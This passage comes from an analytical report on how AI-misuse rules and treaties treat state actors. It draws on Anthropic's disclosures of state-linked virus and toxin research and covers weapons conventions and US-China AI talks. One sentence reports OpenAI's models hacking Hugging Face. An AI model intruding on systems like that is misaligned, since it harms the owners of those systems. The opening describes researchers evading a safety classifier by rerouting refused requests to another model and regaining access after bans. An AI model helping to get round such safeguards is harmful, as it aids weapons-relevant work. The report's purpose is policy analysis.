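Anthropic also published five cases of biological research that could support weapons development, several of which involved state institutions or state-funded programmes. The company did not name the countries or institutions, and it did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. The cases are therefore evidence that state researchers use commercial models for sensitive work, but not that anyone was building a weapon.

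In May 2026, a classifier that screens for dangerous content blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed experiments would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its models. Claude refused it, but this did not stop the researchers from getting help elsewhere, because the platform's developers had arranged for a competitor's model to answer requests that Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude later gave editorial help with its results.

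Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on stronger models, so the researcher could use only older, weaker ones, and Anthropic judged their help to be limited. Anthropic's more capable Opus 5 model drafted a complete grant application on poxviruses for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour. The classifiers did not block the application because it focused on weakening a virus.

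The last two cases involved toxins that could lead to either medicines or weapons, and the classifiers hardly interfered. Anthropic says it designed the classifiers mainly to keep novices from making known biological weapons. An expert investigating new compounds in a national programme is a different kind of user. In one of these cases, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of a toxin and viral proteins vague in official progress reports. This is suspicious, but scientists also hide details from rivals.

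Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Banning every such institution would therefore block a lot of harmless work, while a filter based only on content would miss some of the concerning work.

The texts also differ on conventional weapons. China's framework includes missiles in its weapons passage, but the European and American provisions on CBRN weapons do not cover conventional missiles. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, including a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km. A field test of a guided rocket apparently failed. Anthropic did not identify the group. The Houthis, an armed movement that runs a government few states recognise, control much of northern Yemen,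 so even a firm attribution might not settle whether the users were state actors.

### Alleged state weapons programmes

In its April 2025 report on arms control, the US State Department (2025) raised concerns about four countries' compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. It defines a state programme as an effort approved by a country's leadership to obtain biological agents for possible use as weapons. The findings vary considerably in strength:

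| Country | American finding | The country's own declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme and violates the treaty | "Nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and violates the treaty | Nothing relevant to report in 1990, and no declaration since |
| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes | No biodefence programme, but some defensive studies |
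| China | Military research on toxins raises concerns about compliance | Yearly declarations since 1989, none of which disclose an offensive programme |

The State Department concludes that Russia's government absorbed the Soviet programme and never dismantled it. The department's public evidence includes continuing renovation at a Defence Ministry institute where Soviet scientists worked on turning viruses into weapons. The renovation could also serve defensive research, and readers cannot judge the whole case because the department keeps some information classified.

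The accused governments do not accept these conclusions. When the State Department published its 2021 report, Russian Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova called it "information noise". According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*, she complained that it made false accusations, lacked conclusive evidence and left out America's own imperfect compliance. Russia has since accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work at laboratories in Ukraine, which the United States denies.

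The American allegations about AI are weaker than press coverage suggested. The Washington Times (2025) wrote that China's military was using AI in research on toxins with potential military applications. In the biological section of its report, the State Department says only that China "probably is capable of using" publicly available AI tools for work related to biological weapons. Many governments have that capability, and it is not evidence that China has used AI this way.

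Evidence of chemical weapons is more public because governments have used them. Rosa Hernández and Quinn (2022) reported in *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* that the State Department found that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had failed to meet their obligations under the treaty banning these weapons. Investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had already held President Assad's government in Syria responsible for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, which it denied. The government that replaced Assad's in December 2024 has promised to destroy what remains of the programme. Russia continues to deny responsibility for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England.

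### Aum Shinrikyo and other non-state attempts

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, ran the best-known non-state chemical and biological weapons programme. Its members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands. The sect also tried several times to attack people with biological agents, including anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but none of these attempts is known to have made anyone seriously ill.

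Aum had thousands of followers, a great deal of money and members with scientific degrees. Its failures may have come from a lack of expert advice, which an AI model might now provide, or mainly from difficulty with practical laboratory work, where a chatbot would help less. The record partly supports both explanations, and today's models can give far more practical guidance than a library could in 1993.

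Other non-state attacks have also been much smaller than the largest state ones. Islamic State used mustard gas in Iraq and Syria, to limited effect. In 2001, anthrax letters posted in the United States killed five people. The FBI concluded that a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory had sent them and had acted alone. He died before trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the FBI's conclusion. If the FBI was right, the worst biological attack by a non-state actor in recent American history came from inside a government laboratory. Any exemption for that laboratory would have to be narrow enough that the rules still covered an employee acting alone.

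Iraq's chemical attack on the town of Halabja in 1988 killed several thousand people. A leak from a Soviet military laboratory in 1979 killed more than 60, far more than any known biological attack by terrorists. Judged by past harm alone, a text that names only terrorists leaves out the more dangerous group. AI adds less risk when a state is already well equipped, which is a reason to give terrorists priority, but it doesn't justify omitting states, especially those with small programmes and few experts.

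### Whom the developers' thresholds have in mind

Leading AI companies set their own thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a "High" level for models that could help novices create known biological or chemical threats, and a "Critical" level that includes models that could help experts develop dangerous new ones. Neither level is specific to states, but those experts could include state scientists. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, regardless of who the attacker is. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) refers to actors with low to medium resources, which excludes the largest state programmes but perhaps not those of poor countries.

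Anthropic was the most explicit about state programmes. The 2025 versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a lower CBRN threshold concerning people with a basic technical background and a higher one concerning substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs". The companies revise these documents often, so this wording may not last, but it shows that at least one developer has treated state programmes as a danger in their own right.

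A threshold based on state programmes is harder to turn into a safeguard than one based on novices. Novices, unlike experts, need basic instructions on known weapons, so a classifier can look for requests for them. A state scientist's questions may closely resemble a vaccine researcher's. After the toxin cases, Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities was through programmes for vetted users. A company that runs such a programme has to decide which governments' laboratories to trust, and American and Chinese companies are unlikely to choose the same ones.

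## The case for leaving states out, and the international law meant to bind them

Governments seldom explain at length why rules on AI misuse should leave states out. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* gives reasons in a few sentences, and China's framework gives none. Those sentences, together with what officials commonly say about defence, suggest an argument like this:

1. States have a right to defend themselves, and they need armies and intelligence services to do so.
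2. Civilian AI regulators have no authority over those bodies and no clearance to see their secrets.
3. An army that had to document its AI systems would reveal what it can do.
4. Other law, mainly international law, already restrains states.
5. Therefore, rules on AI misuse should leave states out.

"Leaving states out" could mean exempting a government's own systems or omitting foreign governments from the list of possible misusers. The argument is at best a defence of exempting military and intelligence systems. Its premises give almost no support to omitting foreign governments, because even if a regulator in Brussels or Beijing has no power over a foreign army, it has power over the developer whose model that army might use.

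### Defence, authority and secrecy

Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence, but that right does not cover every weapon. A navy may use AI to track submarines, but not to design a nerve agent if its country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The right of self-defence therefore justifies an exemption only for lawful military work, but the EU's exemption for military systems has no such limit.

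Civilian regulators lack authority over armed forces. NIST cannot give orders to the Pentagon, and the committee that wrote China's framework answers to an internet regulator. But legislators decide who has authority, and they can give the job to someone with security clearance. Biden's 2024 framework for national security agencies did this in part, and Chinese laws routinely tell the Central Military Commission to write its own rules. Governments can also agree to let outsiders in, and international inspectors have worked inside military depots for decades to watch countries destroy their chemical weapons.

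Secrecy is a better reason for leaving states out, especially for cyber operations. A cyber command's model might contain details of unrepaired software flaws, and a leak from the regulator's office could make those flaws useless to the command within days. Still, this is a reason to limit what the army reports and to whom. The EU's code of practice already lets companies redact classified material from a report but still requires them to reduce the risk. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar compromise called managed access, which lets a country cover sensitive equipment during an inspection if it shows in some other way that it is complying. But if the army answers only to its own government, nobody outside the government can tell whether it fulfils its duty.

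### What the weapons treaties forbid

The claim that other law already binds states matters most because, if true, it would make an AI rule unnecessary. EU legislators relied on it for military and defence uses but not for national security, which includes intelligence work.

Some of the relevant law applies to weapons of every kind. The laws of armed conflict require armies to distinguish between soldiers and civilians. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's members to check whether a new weapon would break international law. China has joined the protocol and the United States has not, though the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy. Countries carry out these reviews themselves, usually in private.

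Three treaties deal with particular weapons:

| Treaty | What states may not do | Who may still hold the weapons | How others check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (in force since 1975) | Develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins without a peaceful justification, or help another state to make such weapons | No member, though defensive research is lawful | No inspectorate. Members exchange yearly declarations and can complain to the UN Security Council |
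| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else to do so | No member. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last stocks that members had declared by then | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared sites and chemical plants |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Nuclear-weapon states may not hand the weapons over or help others to get them. Other members may not acquire them | The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 | The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material in the other members. The five accept inspections only voluntarily |

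No comparable treaty covers radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

None of these treaties mentions AI, and for most purposes they don't need to. A ban on developing nerve agents applies whether a chemist uses a notebook or a language model. The treaties also restrict help for other governments. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention must prevent anyone on their territory from developing biological weapons, so an American or Chinese company that helped a foreign army's laboratory make one would cause a legal problem for its own government. China has accepted this duty, so a description of misuse that mentions only extremists and terrorists covers less than China has already promised to prevent.

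Compliance with these treaties is hard to check. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, describes the biological convention as essentially a "gentleman's agreement". The same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon, and some experts have concluded that true verification may be impossible. AI probably makes verification harder. OPCW inspectors can count drums of chemicals, but a model that proposes new toxic compounds leaves nothing in a factory for them to find. The biological convention also doesn't explicitly prohibit research, so a military institute that designs a more dangerous virus on a computer can say it is preparing a vaccine.

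Members have broken these treaties too. The State Department believes that Russia and North Korea both run offensive biological programmes, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention four years before the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. A defender of the exclusions could argue that a government willing to break a treaty would hardly obey an AI regulation. This is a good argument about the government's own laboratory, but it does not apply to commercial developers, whose refusals and monitoring can hinder that laboratory whether or not the government obeys the law.

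The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to keep their nuclear weapons, subject to a duty to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and it does not stop them from using AI to design new warheads. Exempting those states from AI rules because "other law binds them" therefore means relying on a law that permits the activity.

### Cyber operations

No treaty bans cyber weapons, and no agency inspects cyber commands. The UN Charter's prohibition on the use of force probably covers a cyberattack that kills people or destroys a power station, and the laws of armed conflict apply in wartime. Most state hacking is less destructive than that. International law has no general ban on espionage, so a campaign like the one Anthropic reported in 2025 would break the criminal laws of the victims' countries but might not break any treaty.

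Even close allies disagree about how sovereignty applies to intrusions into another country's networks. Britain's government has argued since 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids them, while France maintains that an intrusion can violate its sovereignty.

UN members have endorsed eleven voluntary norms for state behaviour online. These include norms that governments should not damage another country's critical infrastructure or knowingly let hackers operate from their own territory. Talks on state behaviour online now continue in a permanent UN forum called the Global Mechanism. In its *Explanation of vote* at the UN in 2025, the United States accepted the forum but insisted that it must not add exorbitant costs. The United States also rejected references to gender and the UN's development goals in the report that led to the forum.

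Criminal law does not fill the gap for cyber operations. The 2001 Budapest Convention and the UN's 2024 convention on cybercrime require countries to punish people who enter computer systems "without right", but a government considers its own officers to have that right when they follow lawful orders. The claim that other law already binds states is therefore weakest for cyber operations, where developers have the best evidence of states misusing their models.

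### Security Council Resolution 1540

The closest precedent for rules that single out non-state actors is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540*, adopted on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council bind every country. The resolution's definition of a non-state actor, given in a footnote, also depends on whether someone acts under a state's "lawful authority".

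The resolution imposes three main duties on states. They may not support non-state actors who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring or using these weapons, or from assisting or financing attempts to do so. They must also control sensitive materials at home by accounting for them, guarding them, policing borders and regulating exports.

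The resolution's duty to control materials is meant to prevent proliferation in general, so it also covers a company's sales to a foreign government's weapons programme. The controls apply to "technology" only if a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list includes it. A government could therefore bring the weights of a dangerous AI model under the resolution by adding them to its own list. The ban on assistance might apply even to unlisted models, for example when a programmer knowingly adapts one for a terrorist group.

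#### The objection about state arsenals

The permanent members of the Security Council are also the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. They negotiated the early drafts of Resolution 1540 among themselves from October 2003 until March 2004. Datan (2005) reports in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that other governments asked whether the result would legitimise a select group of states' possession of these weapons, and why the drafts did not mention disarmament.

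In response, negotiators removed the phrase "illicit acquisition" of weapons in the last two weeks. It had appeared in some drafts and implied that acquisition could also be licit. They also added two references to disarmament. Datan suspects that the American and British drafters had held back the standard language on disarmament as a bargaining chip. China was the last permanent member to agree, and only after the others dropped the word "interdict", which states could have used to justify stopping ships at sea. Brazil still complained afterwards that the resolution lacked balance between non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful cooperation.

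Supporters can point to paragraph 5, which leaves everyone's rights and duties under the three weapons treaties unchanged. They can argue that the treaties dealt with states and the Council covered what the treaties had missed. This is convincing for biological and chemical weapons, because the treaties forbid all their members to have them. The objection still holds for nuclear weapons, since the rights that paragraph 5 preserves include the privileged position of the Council's five permanent members.

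It is also unclear how the definition applies to people who work partly for a state. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist, ran a network that sold nuclear technology to other countries, including centrifuge parts to Libya. Datan doubts that the resolution would clearly have covered the network, because it was closely tied to the Pakistani state and had deliberately blurred lines of authority. AI developers face the same problem with hacking contractors.

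The resolution is about terrorists and smugglers, and nothing in the negotiations Datan describes suggests that the permanent members wanted a rule on state programmes. This weighs against a broader reading, in which nobody who makes a biological weapon in a country that has joined the convention can be acting under "lawful" authority, so even an army laboratory would count as a non-state actor.

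#### How far the AI rules resemble it

Both the resolution and China's framework describe the threat mainly in terms of terrorists and do not discuss the arsenals of the states behind them. Much like the resolution, the American carve-outs depend on "lawful" government activity.

But Resolution 1540 binds governments, while AI misuse provisions are addressed to developers. The resolution also expressly preserves the treaties that deal with states, which an AI guideline on cyberattacks cannot do because no such treaty exists. A narrow threat description does less harm in an AI guideline than in a criminal statute, because a chatbot's general refusals apply to everyone, while a criminal law against non-state actors applies only to the people it defines.

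The UN convention against nuclear terrorism, a later treaty adopted in 2005, is closer to the EU's reasoning. It does not apply to the actions of a state's military forces in their official duties, insofar as other rules of international law govern those actions. Recital 24 therefore followed an established practice in security law.

### AI agreements that leave the military out

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one proposed by the United States in March and one by China in July. Both concern only AI in the "non-military domain". The American text warns against malicious use of AI without naming who might be responsible, so it does not limit misuse to terrorism.

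The Assembly used the same limit when it created an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. It approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The Associated Press' *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) reports that the two opponents were the United States and Paraguay. The panel can presumably study whether a chatbot helps amateurs make a pathogen, but it is much less clear that it could study an army's biodefence institute asking the same chatbot the same questions.

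A Russian draft that a General Assembly committee approved in November 2026 again deals with non-military uses. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a vote of 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies, and the EU that it pre-empted another UN process. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural. The Russian newspaper Kommersant lists North Korea among the co-sponsors, so Russia and North Korea, both of which the United States accuses of having offensive biological programmes, backed a text that leaves out military uses.

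The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it. Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. The EU AI Act's exemption has no equivalent condition. The Council's founding statute of 1949 already excluded defence from its work.

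### Votes and signatures on military AI

Governments discuss military AI separately, mostly at the UN and at a series of summits on its responsible use known as REAIM. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe these efforts as growing in both breadth and depth during 2025. American and Chinese support did not grow with them:

| Text | United States | China |
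|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| General Assembly resolution on military AI, 2024 | Voted for | Did not vote against |
| General Assembly resolution on military AI, 2025 | Voted against | Did not vote against |
| General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Voted against | Did not vote against |
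| REAIM declaration, Spain, 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The American reversal on the resolution about military AI is the clearest change. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* notes that the United States joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in opposing it, a year after supporting a similar text. The United Nations recorded 167 votes in favour. The resolution did little more than arrange a three-day exchange of views, but the American delegation saw it as a step towards a "global governance regime" that would centralise control over AI and American soldiers. It also called the United States the "gold standard" for military AI, citing the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and ethical principles.

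The resolution on nuclear command demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that integrate AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. All the recognised nuclear powers except China opposed it, including the United States, which had joined China in 2024 in endorsing human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A vote against the resolution is therefore weak evidence that a government wants machines to make that decision. Such a government may object to the mention of the "total elimination" of nuclear weapons in the text, or to the UN supervising its arsenal.

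Only 35 of the 85 countries at the 2026 summit in Spain signed the declaration on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The article quotes a Beijing Daily reporter who says the United States refused because it fears losing its technological lead if international rules slow its military. China may have refused for a similar reason, since it is trying to catch up.

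UN members met in Geneva in June 2026 to discuss military AI, but the United States did not attend. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, and participants agreed on little except further consultations.

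Talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with a commitment to develop rules by 2028, as the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. Negotiators left open whether the rules would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The talks fell short despite broad support, as 163 states had backed a resolution on these weapons in October, by Stop Killer Robots' count.

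None of these texts covers help with CBRN weapons or cyber espionage. Armies may be excluded from civilian AI rules because governments deal with them elsewhere, but there governments have so far made mostly voluntary commitments about how armies select targets and control weapons.

### Does the focus on CBRN misuse protect military AI?

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, object to the misuse rules' focus on CBRN weapons as much as to their exceptions. They argue that debate over hypothetical CBRN dangers has crowded out discussion of how militaries already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. Commercial models learn from personal data, and nobody can reliably prevent that data from contributing to surveillance or targeting, including by an adversary. Militaries that build on these models also give attackers new ways into their systems.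 Policies designed for CBRN weapons, such as thresholds for computing power and limits on releasing model weights, solve neither problem. Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that governments may have to keep military systems, and personal data, separate from commercial models.

Events since 2024 support part of this. Klare says American forces used an AI system called Maven to help identify targets in Iran during airstrikes between February and April 2026. The rules on CBRN weapons and cyberattacks also did not cover the Malian surveillance system or the uses at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, so Anthropic had to rely on its contract in that dispute.

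A defender of the CBRN rules can answer that the rules did not create this gap. The EU's military exemption is older than its rules on general-purpose models, and the Council of Europe excluded defence decades before concerns about chatbots and pathogens arose. Dropping the CBRN rules would not bring any targeting systems under supervision. The danger is also less hypothetical than it was in 2024, because Anthropic has since found state-linked virus and toxin research on its own service.

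This answers the claim that one concern caused the neglect of the other, but attention may still be limited. Officials and testers have spent years working out how to measure whether a model helps with a pathogen, and they have no comparable public test for whether it leads an army to choose the wrong target. More military testing may take place in secret, in which case outsiders cannot judge how serious the neglect is.

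### Two proposals that would apply to states

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal would use AI to check on the convention's member governments rather than restrict their use of AI.

The offer was surprising because the United States had rejected a verification protocol in 2001 after years of negotiation and, as Fluegel notes, had been evasive about the idea ever since. Russia called the proposal "brilliant". Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI Supports Tech-Driven Solutions to Modernize BWC Compliance* welcomed the attention from a head of state. The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* points out that the passage lacked detail but was probably official policy, since Trump read it from a prepared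 text.

AI could help by searching public information for signs of a hidden programme, such as unusual purchases or a group of scientists who suddenly stop publishing. It could not determine from the outside whether a laboratory was making a vaccine or a weapon, the problem that has prevented verification for fifty years. Fluegel therefore valued the speech mainly as a political opportunity, and in December 2025 thought the opportunity was fading because nothing had followed.

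Members of the convention are still negotiating. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that a working group must make recommendations in seven areas, including compliance and verification, before a review conference in 2027. The group had five days of negotiations left after its August session. It had made progress on a mechanism for following new science, but controls on transfers of biological materials and technology remained deeply contested.

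Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the other proposal to the Security Council by video link on 23 September 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes its three steps. Countries would begin with narrow agreements that all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system.

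*Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei used the familiar example of bioterrorists to illustrate misuse. But an agreement between countries not to use AI for biological weapons would also bind their own laboratories. The ban alone would add little for members of the existing convention, because they have already promised not to make these weapons by any method. Verification would add much more, as would a duty on governments to supervise the developers on their territory.

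In *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*, Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report that Amodei also wanted countries to find ways of verifying what models can do and to agree on common testing standards. This seems feasible for commercial models, which several governments could test in the same way. It would be harder for a model that a defence ministry trains and runs on its own computers, because inspectors would first have to learn that it exists. Roytburg objects that extensive testing and verification suit the few companies that can afford them, including Anthropic.

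The American government rejected the general idea at the same meeting. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global governance structure. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on 24 September he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). American prosecutors can charge a terrorist or even a foreign officer, but they cannot inspect a foreign weapons laboratory. Trump's own plan for the biological convention would have needed inspections or something like them, though under American rather than UN leadership.

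## What Washington and Beijing have agreed about misuse, from 2024 to November 2026

The Trump administration rejects global controls on AI but has discussed the subject directly with China, as the Biden administration did. The two governments have agreed in writing to only one specific limit on their own use of AI, which is to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. They have agreed on less about misuse by others. In May 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a planned protocol against non-state actors, but China's announcement of the same talks did not mention it.

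Much of the evidence comes from readouts, the summaries governments publish of their meetings. Each government chooses what to include, so the evidence for a commitment is stronger if both readouts contain it. An official's remark in a television interview is weaker evidence, especially of what the other side accepted.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University's centre for AI governance. Their officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a meeting about military uses of AI to which the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces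 New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the dialogue partly as a way to stabilise relations, much like earlier talks on climate, whereas the Americans saw it as specialised work on managing risks.

Each government published its own account of the talks. The White House said American officials had raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", but did not explain what China had done. China's foreign ministry complained about American restrictions on Chinese AI and called for the UN to be the main forum for governing the technology. Neither government announced a commitment about terrorists or its own conduct. In later statements about the talks, American officials did not repeat the accusation that the Chinese government itself misuses AI.

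On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met again in Lima. In their readouts, both governments affirmed, in almost identical words, the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible" manner, a phrase China had already used in its Global AI Governance Initiative. Both passages are about the two states' own conduct, so neither identifies a misuser.

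The nuclear statement changed China's public position more than America's. The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 an American official had urged China and Russia to make similar promises. The statement still lets a military use AI to detect incoming missiles or suggest a response, as long as a person decides whether to launch. It does not cover hacking or the use of AI to design weapons, and the two presidents set up no way to check compliance.

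According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), the Geneva talks produced the statement. The two governments never held a second round under Biden. Xi mentioned AI as a promising area for cooperation when he met Trump in South Korea in October 2025, but formal talks did not resume until 2026.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, soon after Anthropic's Mythos model exposed serious flaws in widely used software. On 14 May, Lawder reported for Reuters that the two delegations were discussing "guardrails" for AI and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. American officials feared that criminals or terrorists could use Mythos to disrupt financial markets.

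Bessent later called the planned talks one of the summit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment, and said they aimed to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Of the American accounts of talks with China since 2024, his describes the threat in terms closest to those of China's own framework. It also leaves out the two governments, so a protocol with that aim would not stop a Chinese or American cyber command from using the models unless it contained a further rule that Bessent did not mention.

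In the interview that Lawder reported, Bessent said China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that there would probably be no discussions if China were ahead. He expected to put American best practices and values into the protocol and then "roll those out to the world".

China's accounts were much less specific. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout of the 14 May talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), covers trade, Taiwan and better use of military-to-military channels but does not mention AI. Five days later, in answer to a journalist's question, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had discussed AI and agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo speaks of improving AI governance for the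 benefit of humanity but does not mention a protocol, non-state actors or anyone else who might misuse AI.

These accounts are consistent. Guo confirmed that there would be a dialogue, and Bessent said what he expected it to cover. But Guo's statement is not evidence that China had accepted Bessent's agenda. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a broader agenda, calling for a "race to the top" on safety and for both countries to check their brakes before setting off.

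Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, another member of Trump's delegation, described a looser result. In Singapore on 30 May, he said the two countries had agreed to keep talking as the technology developed. Mitchell (2026), in *Hegseth: US and China Agreed to Keep Talking About AI Guardrails*, took this to mean that they would discuss whether to set guardrails together at all. Hegseth welcomed such conversations but said it was America's job "to run the fastest" and that the War Department was doing everything it could to stay ahead. He announced no limit on his department's use of AI.

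Four weeks after the summit, the Commerce Department banned foreign access to Anthropic's models. The American government was therefore treating foreign states as possible misusers in its export policy, while Bessent spoke only of non-state actors when he described the talks.

#### Unofficial Chinese proposals

Chinese scholars published their own ideas for the dialogue around the time of the summit. They were not speaking for their government, but some of their proposals were more detailed than anything officials had announced. Concordia AI summarises several:

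- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University favours narrow cooperation on shared risks, including the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors. She suggests technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents.
- Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, would extend the nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia, and work out more detailed controls. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Terrorist misuse appears on a separate list of non-military subjects.
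- Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, threats to critical infrastructure and AI in nuclear command. Cai rejects any arrangement in which the United States alone defines the risks and China has to comply.

Sun's and Cai's proposals on nuclear command would restrain states directly, while Xiao's proposal on incidents would help them avoid misunderstandings. She warns that one country might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack by the other. If officials could quickly explain what had happened, they might prevent retaliation.

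### New York, September 2026

Bessent had said in May that talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials were planning a meeting before Xi's visit to Washington.

By then, Bessent's description of the agenda had changed. *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes a statement in which he spoke of "avoiding shared risks" and of preventing the two countries' AI systems from splitting apart. He expected to discuss closed and open-weight models. The statement did not mention non-state actors. "Shared risks" could include terrorists, accidents or an arms race, so the phrase does not show whether the Americans still wanted the protocol.

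Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend of 19–20 September. He told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, but he did not name any attacker. ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) quotes him as wanting "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" and more transparency between the two leading AI powers.

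Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirmed that the teams had discussed AI. According to ABC News, Xinhua gave no specifics, so its account neither supported nor disputed Bessent's description of the proposal. Roytburg notes that China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI. It was the first under Trump, but the two countries had held AI talks in Geneva two years earlier.

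A notification mechanism requires each government to inform the other but doesn't limit what either may do. It could still be useful. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If an American model did something similar to a Chinese hospital, officials in Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. The mechanism would be less useful if a government had ordered the intrusion, because it would have little reason to report it.

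### Xi's visit to Washington

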